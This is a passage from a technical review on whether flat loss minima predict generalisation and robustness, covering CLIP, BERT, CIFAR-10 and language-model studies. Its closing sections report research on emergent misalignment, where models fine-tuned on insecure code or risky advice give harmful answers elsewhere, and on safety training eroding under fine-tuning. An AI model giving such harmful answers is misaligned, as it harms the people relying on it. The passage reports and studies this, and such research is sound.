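Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the reversal to the learning rate used in fine-tuning. A high learning rate leads to flatter solutions, but it also moves the weights further from the original CLIP model, whose features are robust because they come from far more varied data than ImageNet. Models fine-tuned at high rates therefore end up flatter and worse under shift. Losing those features matters less on ordinary ImageNet images, because the model learns what it needs for them during fine-tuning.

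A third factor that affects both sharpness and error can produce a correlation of either sign between them. Suppose the learning rate has a correlation of −0.8 with sharpness and 0.7 with error, and sharpness has no effect on error. If the relationships are linear, the correlation between sharpness and error is −0.8 × 0.7 = −0.56. When a network trains from scratch, a higher learning rate often reduces error instead. If the learning rate's correlation with error is −0.7, the correlation between sharpness and error becomes 0.56, and flatness appears to reduce error even though it still has no effect.

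Flatness can be useful even when sharpness and error are negatively correlated. With each quantity measured in standard deviations, error might rise by 0.2 per unit of sharpness at a fixed learning rate, and by 0.9 per unit of learning rate at fixed sharpness. If the correlation between sharpness and learning rate is −0.8, the overall correlation between sharpness and error is 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.52. The CLIP result therefore shows that flatness is a poor guide for choosing among these models, but not that flattening one of them would make it less robust.

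The learning-rate explanation fits the data, since models fine-tuned at higher learning rates had lower sharpness and higher error on the shifted sets. However, the researchers present it as a hypothesis and did not compare CLIP models fine-tuned at the same rate. If the learning rate were the whole explanation, the negative correlation between sharpness and error should disappear among such models.

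The same problem affects older evidence for flatness. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the learning rate, batch size and momentum all affect the noise in SGD. Studies of sharpness commonly vary several of these settings and treat the results as separate comparisons, though they may all reflect a single trend.

### BERT models that differ only in their random seed

The learning rate cannot explain the results in the third part of the study, because all the models used the same one. McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned BERT, a language model, 100 times on MNLI, a dataset where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Andriushchenko and colleagues picked 50 of these models at random.

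The models were about equally accurate on MNLI but differed widely on HANS, a test designed to catch classifiers that rely on shared words. For example, "the judge thanked the clerk" does not imply "the clerk thanked the judge", although the two sentences contain the same words. On one part of HANS, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

The researchers highlight worst-case sharpness with ρ = 0.0005. Its correlation with error never exceeded 0.04 on MNLI or the three parts of HANS they used, so it could not identify the models that had avoided the shortcut.

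Their full results are less uniform. Average-case correlations ranged from −0.58 to 0.24, and two-thirds of them were negative. The −0.58 came from the part of HANS on which the models differed most. A correlation that strong among 50 models is very unlikely to be due to chance, even though the researchers computed 48 correlations for these models. In this case, flatter models relied more on the shortcut. Differences in training settings cannot explain this, and the researchers did not identify the cause.

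### ResNets and transformers on CIFAR-10

These groups might have hidden a real benefit of flatness because most of the models were transformers, most had learned from large datasets, and many had stopped short of a minimum. In the fourth part of the study, the researchers tested these possibilities by training 200 ResNet-18s and 200 small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and keeping only those with a training error of at most 1%. They varied the learning rate, the radius used in SAM, data augmentation and mixup, which trains a network on blends of two images and their labels. The shifted test set contains the CIFAR-10 test images with corruptions such as noise and blur.

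Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation and mixup settings, flatter networks tended to have lower test error by many of the measures. This pattern did not hold across all the ResNets together. For the version of adaptive sharpness the researchers highlight, τ was 0.30 with normalised scores and −0.36 with raw scores. On corrupted images, the figures were 0.18 and −0.42.

Correlations between sharpness and error were more consistently negative for the vision transformers. Across 12 definitions of sharpness, each measured at four radii, all 48 correlations with ordinary test error were negative, from −0.04 to −0.68, as were 47 of the 48 with error on corrupted images. Neither large datasets nor early stopping can therefore fully explain why flatness failed to predict accuracy in the other groups.

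Correcting for the size of the weights did not reliably help either. For the ResNets, every version of ordinary sharpness correlated weakly and positively with error, from 0.14 to 0.30, while many versions of adaptive sharpness, which makes this correction, correlated negatively.

### Limits of the correlations

The ImageNet results partly depend on models that were not at a minimum. For such models, worst-case sharpness at a small radius mostly measures the slope of the loss. Average-case sharpness avoids this problem because random uphill and downhill changes cancel. It also gave the best results of the sharpness measures for the 56 transformers trained from scratch. The CIFAR-10 experiment reduces the concern about slope but does not remove it for the larger models.

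The choice of search method matters less. On CIFAR-10, searching for the worst weight change for 200 steps instead of 20 made no visible difference, and neither did measuring sharpness on groups of 16 examples instead of 128. The study did not test relative flatness or basin volume, which are other definitions of flatness.

Adaptive sharpness also has a particular weakness when applied to transformers. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites recent work arguing that transformers have more symmetries than simple rescaling, and that a meaningful measure must account for them. For example, an attention layer multiplies two weight matrices together, and one can rotate both without changing their product. Such a rotation might turn a pair of weights (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Adaptive sharpness does not allow a weight of zero to change, so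 it permits changes to only one of these weights before the rotation but to both afterwards. Such differences could obscure a real relationship in the transformer groups, though they would not explain the results for ResNets.

Finally, the study compares models that differ in many ways at once. Its results can refute the claim that flatter models generally predict better, because that claim is about correlation, but they cannot show what effect changing only the sharpness would have.

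### Results that favour flatness under shift

Flatter models did have lower error on some other shifts, including the PACS experiments by Cha and colleagues and the rotated digits. But a third factor could explain these results too. Weight averaging, for instance, leads to flatter minima and also reduces the variance of the predictions, so it could produce a positive correlation between flatness and accuracy even if flatness had no effect.

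Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, propose that data augmentation makes models more robust by leading them to flatter minima. As in the theory of relative flatness, they treat small changes to the input as equivalent to small changes to the weights. If augmentation covers a small neighbourhood of each training image, a network that fits the augmented data must therefore tolerate some changes to its weights. They report that augmentations which produce many images close to the originals improve robustness most consistently.

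Their theorem shows that the sharpest exact fit to the augmented data is at least as flat as the sharpest exact fit to the original data. It does not show that training with augmentation finds a flatter minimum, because either training run might end at a solution much flatter than its worst case. Like the bound for SWAD, their bound on error under shift is limited by a separate term for the shift, which flatness does not reduce.

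The idea is more convincing when the shift is a small disturbance of the inputs. *Understanding Flatness in Generative Models* (2025) studies diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many steps. During generation, each step works on the model's own imperfect output, which differs slightly from the noisy images used in training. This mismatch tended to affect flatter models less. A sketch differs much more from a photograph, so the result provides little evidence about shifts of that size.

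### Sharper networks that handle corrupted images better

A more recent study, *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), controls the comparison more closely. The researchers trained ResNet-18s, VGG19s (an older type of convolutional network) and vision transformers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They compared ordinary training against weight decay, data augmentation and SAM, using ten random seeds for each. Networks with the same seed started from the same weights and received the training data in the same order.

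The sharpness measures were the Fisher–Rao norm, relative flatness where memory allowed, and the average change in loss at 100 nearby points. Accuracy on corrupted images was averaged over many types of corruption at five levels of severity. The table gives results for the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.001, except in the last row, where the learning rate differs. Higher values of both sharpness measures in the table mean a sharper solution.

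| Training | Test accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Relative flatness | Fisher–Rao norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.0% | 58.6% | 34.6 | 0.032 |
| Weight decay | 72.1% | 58.6% | 59.8 | 0.065 |
| SAM | 79.4% | 66.3% | 75.1 | 0.107 |
| Augmentation | 88.6% | 68.8% | 2,903 | 3.94 |
| Augmentation and SAM | 90.8% | 71.4% | 4,971 | 5.57 |
| Ordinary, learning rate 0.01 | 83.8% | 70.8% | 16.6 | 0.015 |

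At the lower learning rate, the sharper networks were generally more accurate on both ordinary and corrupted images. The best network was also better calibrated, and its predictions varied less between seeds. But raising the learning rate tenfold made the ordinary network flatter and more accurate. Whether flatness appears to help therefore depends on which setting the researcher changes. The last two networks in the table are about equally accurate on corrupted images, although their relative flatness differs by a factor of 300.

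This may also explain the CIFAR-10 results of Andriushchenko and colleagues. Among networks trained with the same augmentation, a higher learning rate may lower both sharpness and error, while adding augmentation may raise sharpness and lower error. If so, the two effects will partly cancel when all the networks are compared together.

Sharper networks were not always more accurate. On CIFAR-100, SAM made the VGG19 eight times sharper, as measured by relative flatness, but lowered its accuracy from 57.5% to 56.1% on ordinary images and from 40.7% to 39.7% on corrupted ones. On TinyImageNet, SAM raised the VGG19's accuracy on ordinary images from 60.4% to 63.8% with no statistically significant increase in sharpness. Augmentation made the network far sharper and lowered its accuracy on ordinary images to 57.8%, but raised its accuracy on corrupted images from 39.1% to 42.4%.

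SAM's radius also had no consistent relationship with accuracy under distribution shift. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.0025 gave a slightly flatter network than ordinary training and raised accuracy on corrupted images from 58.6% to 60.1%. A radius of 0.25 gave a much sharper network and 68.5% accuracy. At 0.5, the network was still much sharper than the ordinary one, but accuracy fell to 52.8%.

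To support their view that sharpness reflects the complexity of the learned function, the researchers trained small networks to separate two classes of points arranged in concentric circles. Moving the circles closer together raised both relative flatness and the Fisher–Rao norm, though every network still classified all training and test points correctly. A sharp minimum can therefore reflect a narrow gap between classes rather than memorisation.

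A simpler explanation for much of the increase under augmentation is that the augmented networks were less confident on their training data. Relative flatness contains the factor p(1 − p), where p is a predicted probability. Ordinary training ended with an average loss of about 0.0001, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9999 for the correct class. If augmentation left that probability at 0.99, the factor would be about 100 times larger, enough to account for the 84-fold rise in relative flatness. The augmented networks had not quite finished fitting their data after 100 epochs, when their training accuracy was about 99%. The study did not normalise the output scores, so its results cannot separate this effect from a real difference in the learned function.

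Matching the seeds rules out lucky starting weights as an explanation, but augmentation still changes the training data, the final loss and the learned function together. The researchers therefore leave open how training method, learned function and sharpness affect one another.

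## Language models with equal training loss and different behaviour on new tasks

Many comparisons of flat and sharp networks are hard to interpret because the networks also differ in how well, or how confidently, they fit the training data. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) avoided much of this problem in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* by building language models that make almost the same predictions in pretraining but differ in how well they perform on other tasks.

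### Models that predict the same words

The models learned to predict a hidden word in a sentence. Liu and colleagues generated the sentences themselves, using a random grammar, a simpler process with hidden states, or an existing language model limited to 2,000 common tokens. They could therefore calculate the true probability of each hidden word and the lowest loss any model could reach. For the grammar, this minimum is 3.196 rather than zero because the visible words do not fully determine the hidden one. A model close to the minimum must predict nearly the true probabilities, so all such models make nearly the same predictions.

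They obtained models with nearly equal loss by continuing to train after the loss had levelled off, by making the model larger, and by adding an objective designed to worsen its performance on other tasks. They then trained a linear classifier to predict parts of a sentence's grammatical structure from the model's internal representation. The table compares two transformers with 235 million weights and a hypothetical model whose representation is the list of true probabilities.

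| Model | Pretraining loss | Accuracy, task A | Accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| True probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The model with the lowest possible loss has the lowest accuracy on both tasks, so pretraining loss alone cannot explain how useful a representation is.

The trace of the Hessian tracked accuracy more closely than training loss did, with lower traces accompanying higher accuracy. On a third task, the ordinary model reached 55.7% accuracy with a trace of 8.0, and the spoiled model reached 50.2% with a trace of 19.3. As model size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%. When training continued after the loss had levelled off, the trace fell while accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points on the grammar and 4.0 on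 the hidden-state process.

Confidence cannot account for much of this, since the models assign nearly the same probabilities, but other differences might. The spoiling objective acts directly on the representation and could raise the trace as a side effect. Model size may also confound the comparison. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) found a rank correlation of −0.90 between trace per weight and answer quality across nine pretrained models, but it shrank to about −0.15 after they allowed for model size. Continued training is the cleanest of the three comparisons, because the architecture and the objective stay the same.

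Training the linear classifier also does not change the pretrained weights, so flatness cannot have helped by protecting them from change. If flatness matters here, it must be because flatter models have more useful features.

*Nexus* (2026) explains the same kind of result differently. Its pretraining method makes the gradients from different training tasks more alike, which lowers the loss on later tasks at nearly the same pretraining loss. The paper proposes that this happens because the minima for the separate tasks lie closer together. Closeness is a different property from flatness, since the average of two quadratic losses with curvature 1 also has curvature 1, however far apart their minima are.

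### How training could reach the flatter model

Liu and colleagues proved that, if the minima form a smooth connected surface, SGD moves towards a lower trace of the Hessian after it reaches the minimum loss. Even a perfect language model cannot predict every word, so the gradient from a single batch is not zero at the minimum. The covariance of this gradient noise equals the Hessian, so the noise is strongest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. The noise moves the weights along the surface of minima over the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. The proof covers plain SGD, but the experiments used AdamW.

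They also proved that in a small artificial language, the flattest solution is the useful one. Each sentence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and the network must identify a hidden one. In a sentence of six brackets, three of the five visible ones are of one kind and two are of the other, so the hidden one is of the rarer kind. A network can solve this by computing the difference between the two counts with two ReLU units, or by combining many random features. Counting gives the lowest trace because only one of its units is active at a time. With random features, active units partly cancel one another, which raises the trace as it did on the parity task.

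The new task is to report the difference for random strings of brackets. In pretraining the difference was always 1 or −1, but in a random string of six it can be as large as 6. Once the flattest network has a new output layer fitted to n random strings, it gives the exact difference for all others with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, so flatness does lead to correct extrapolation in this case.

Extrapolation is possible here because the network has no biases and the required answer continues in a straight line beyond the training range. If the new task were to report only how far the difference exceeds 3, the same two units could not represent the answer. The grammar and hidden-state experiments do not test extrapolation, because their new tasks use sentences from the pretraining distribution. Liu and colleagues left other distributions to future work.

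### Longer pretraining and more sensitive weights

Outside such artificial languages, more pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with one billion weights, from different stages of pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the first scored up to 3% lower than the second on instruction-following and about 2% lower on general tests such as science questions. Overall, it only matched a fine-tuned version pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Models with 7 billion weights showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens.

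Springer and colleagues then pretrained small models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did steadily more damage the longer a model had been pretrained. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Beyond some point, the added damage exceeded the improvement from further pretraining, and this point came earlier for larger changes to the weights.

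A two-layer linear network shows why. It learns the features of its task one at a time, starting with the strongest. If the network has width d and the noise has standard deviation γ in each weight, learning a feature of strength σ changes the expected loss under noise by about

2dγ²σ − σ².

The first term is the extra loss that noise can now cause, and the second is the improvement from knowing the feature. With d = 100 and γ = 0.05, a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, while a feature of strength 0.3 raises it by 0.06. Without noise, learning either feature would have lowered the loss. Here the better solution is also the sharper one, as it was when Fan and colleagues trained image classifiers on more data.

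This need not contradict the finding that continued training lowers the trace, because the two experiments concern different stages of training. Liu and colleagues kept training their models after the loss on the text could fall no further. Springer and colleagues point out that pretraining on web text rarely reaches that point.

The main cause may be the learning rate schedule rather than the number of tokens. Pretraining usually ends with a gradual reduction in the learning rate, and Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that this reduction makes the model sharper. They measured sharpness as the change in a model's predictions when they added random noise to its weights. In two models pretrained mostly at a constant rate, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B, sharpness stayed level until the rate began to fall and then rose steeply.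 In SmolLM3-3B, forgetting after fine-tuning jumped at the same point in pretraining.

The stability limit of 2/η would explain this, because a smaller learning rate η allows a larger λmax. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) gives evidence that such a limit operates in language models. In a small GPT-style model trained with AdamW at a constant rate, sharpness rose to the limit and oscillated around it when the measure accounted for AdamW's separate step for each weight. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which noisier training tends to find wide basins and less noisy training finds deeper ones with lower loss. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence linking falling learning rates to sharpness is correlational.

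### Changes to the weights and changes to the inputs

Fine-tuning changes the weights by some amount Δ, so the usual approximation for small changes near a minimum applies directly. The pretraining loss rises by about

½‖Δ‖²κ,

where κ is the curvature in the direction of Δ.

Watts and colleagues, who found that using SAM in pretraining reduces forgetting, tested this explanation on models with 60 million weights. SAM lowered κ along the actual fine-tuning path. The formula usually predicted more damage than occurred, especially after long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper bound than as a prediction. SAM's advantage remained when they compared models with equal pretraining loss, which rules out the explanation that models trained with SAM forgot less only because they had learned less.

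Their largest test, on a model with one billion weights, is the strongest recent evidence that flatness in pretraining is useful. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version averaged 42.9 on a set of benchmarks and the standard version 43.2. SAM reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on one mathematics dataset, by 22% after another and by 35% after general instruction data, but gave no benefit after text about music. In the smaller models, lowering the learning rate over a shorter period at the end of training also helped. Pretraining loss was lowest when this period was the last 20% of training, but the best balance between learning and forgetting came from the shortest period they tried, 5%.

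Extrapolation, unlike fine-tuning, keeps the weights fixed and changes the inputs. In the two-feature model, adding random noise with standard deviation 0.1 to each weight raises the training loss by about 0.01 for the solution that uses only x₁ and by 0.03 for the one that uses only x₂. The solution that uses x₁ is therefore more robust to changes in the weights, even if x₁ stops predicting the label.

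Robustness to weight changes can still matter for safety. According to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), the effects of safety training depend on a small number of sharply curved directions in weight space. Fine-tuning on harmless data may at first avoid these directions, but the curvature of the fine-tuning loss bends the weights' path towards them. The theory predicts that the damage grows with the fourth power of training time, because a steady bend moves the weights along these directions by a distance proportional to time squared, and the damage grows with the square of that distance. Twice as much fine-tuning would therefore do 16 times as much damage.

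### Flatness measured after fine-tuning

O'Neill and colleagues tested whether the flatness of a fine-tuned model predicts its quality. They scored 224 versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned for four business tasks at various learning rates and batch sizes, and grouped them by base model and fine-tuning method. In all four groups, lower validation loss correlated with better task performance, with rank correlations from −0.38 to −0.88. The trace, which measures flatness, predicted performance less well, and in one group the sharper models did better. Among pairs of models with almost equal loss, the flatter one did better in 57% to 77% of pairs, depending on the group.

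The trace was more strongly linked to general instruction-following, which the business tasks had not taught. Across eight models, one trained with AdamW and one with Muon for each of four tasks, the rank correlation between the trace and this ability was −0.71, just short of the magnitude of about 0.74 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. The Muon model was flatter and followed instructions better in all four pairs. However, Muon could have caused both differences separately, and differences in weight scale can distort comparisons of flatness between training algorithms.

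The formula for forgetting does not explain this link either, because O'Neill and colleagues measured the curvature of the fine-tuning loss, not the pretraining loss. The trace and the decline in general ability may instead both reflect how fine-tuning changed the model. Rofin and colleagues found that, at equal fine-tuning loss, models fine-tuned at high learning rates did worse on general tests than those fine-tuned at low rates. The internal representations of the high-rate models had also moved further from the original model's, much as Andriushchenko and colleagues suggested for CLIP.

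### Narrow and general solutions in emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can also produce new behaviour on inputs that have little to do with the training examples. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, including ones about its own goals, which they called emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues then produced the same effect by fine-tuning on bad advice in narrow areas, such as risky financial recommendations.

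A model trained on examples of risky financial advice can fit them by learning to give bad advice only about money, or by learning to give bad advice in general. The two solutions agree on every training example but differ on other questions, such as those about health. The same ambiguity arises with two redundant features, but here the alternatives are ways of behaving rather than features.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues showing that training reaches the general solution much more easily than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability. Stability is closer to flatness, since a stable solution tolerates small changes. But if the general solution is both more stable and more efficient, either property could explain why training favours it.

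Zhang and colleagues looked for a less harmful solution by varying the learning-rate schedule. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with rates that fell smoothly, restarted or cycled up and down, to try to reach different minima. They then looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss also behaved better in general. The largest such advantage was small and shrank as they collected more answers, as expected if it came from random variation. Either the runs reached the same minimum, or they reached different minima with the same fault. The researchers tested only one model and dataset and did not measure flatness, so these schedules may have missed a narrow solution with equally low loss.

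But models do not always learn the general solution. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on secure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became broadly misaligned in both of their runs. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the task before the misalignment became detectable. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, it became detectable at step 8 of 40. In five of the seven runs, stopping early avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the performance on the task.

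A model can therefore learn most of a narrow task without learning the general behaviour. But the early checkpoints had not finished fitting the data, so they are not examples of narrow solutions with the same loss as the final model. As with grokking, behaviour on new inputs depends partly on how long training continues, and a measurement taken only at the end would not show this.

If stability does favour general solutions, it could help predict what a model will do on questions unlike its training examples, which is more than the curvature results for inactive units would suggest. This would apply to both wanted and unwanted behaviour. A developer who fine-tunes a model on careful medical advice may hope that it becomes careful about everything, and a preference for the general solution would help. If the training data were risky financial advice, the same preference would produce a model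 that also gives dangerous answers about health. In the bracket language, the flattest solution was the right one because the new task required exactly the quantity it had learned to compute.
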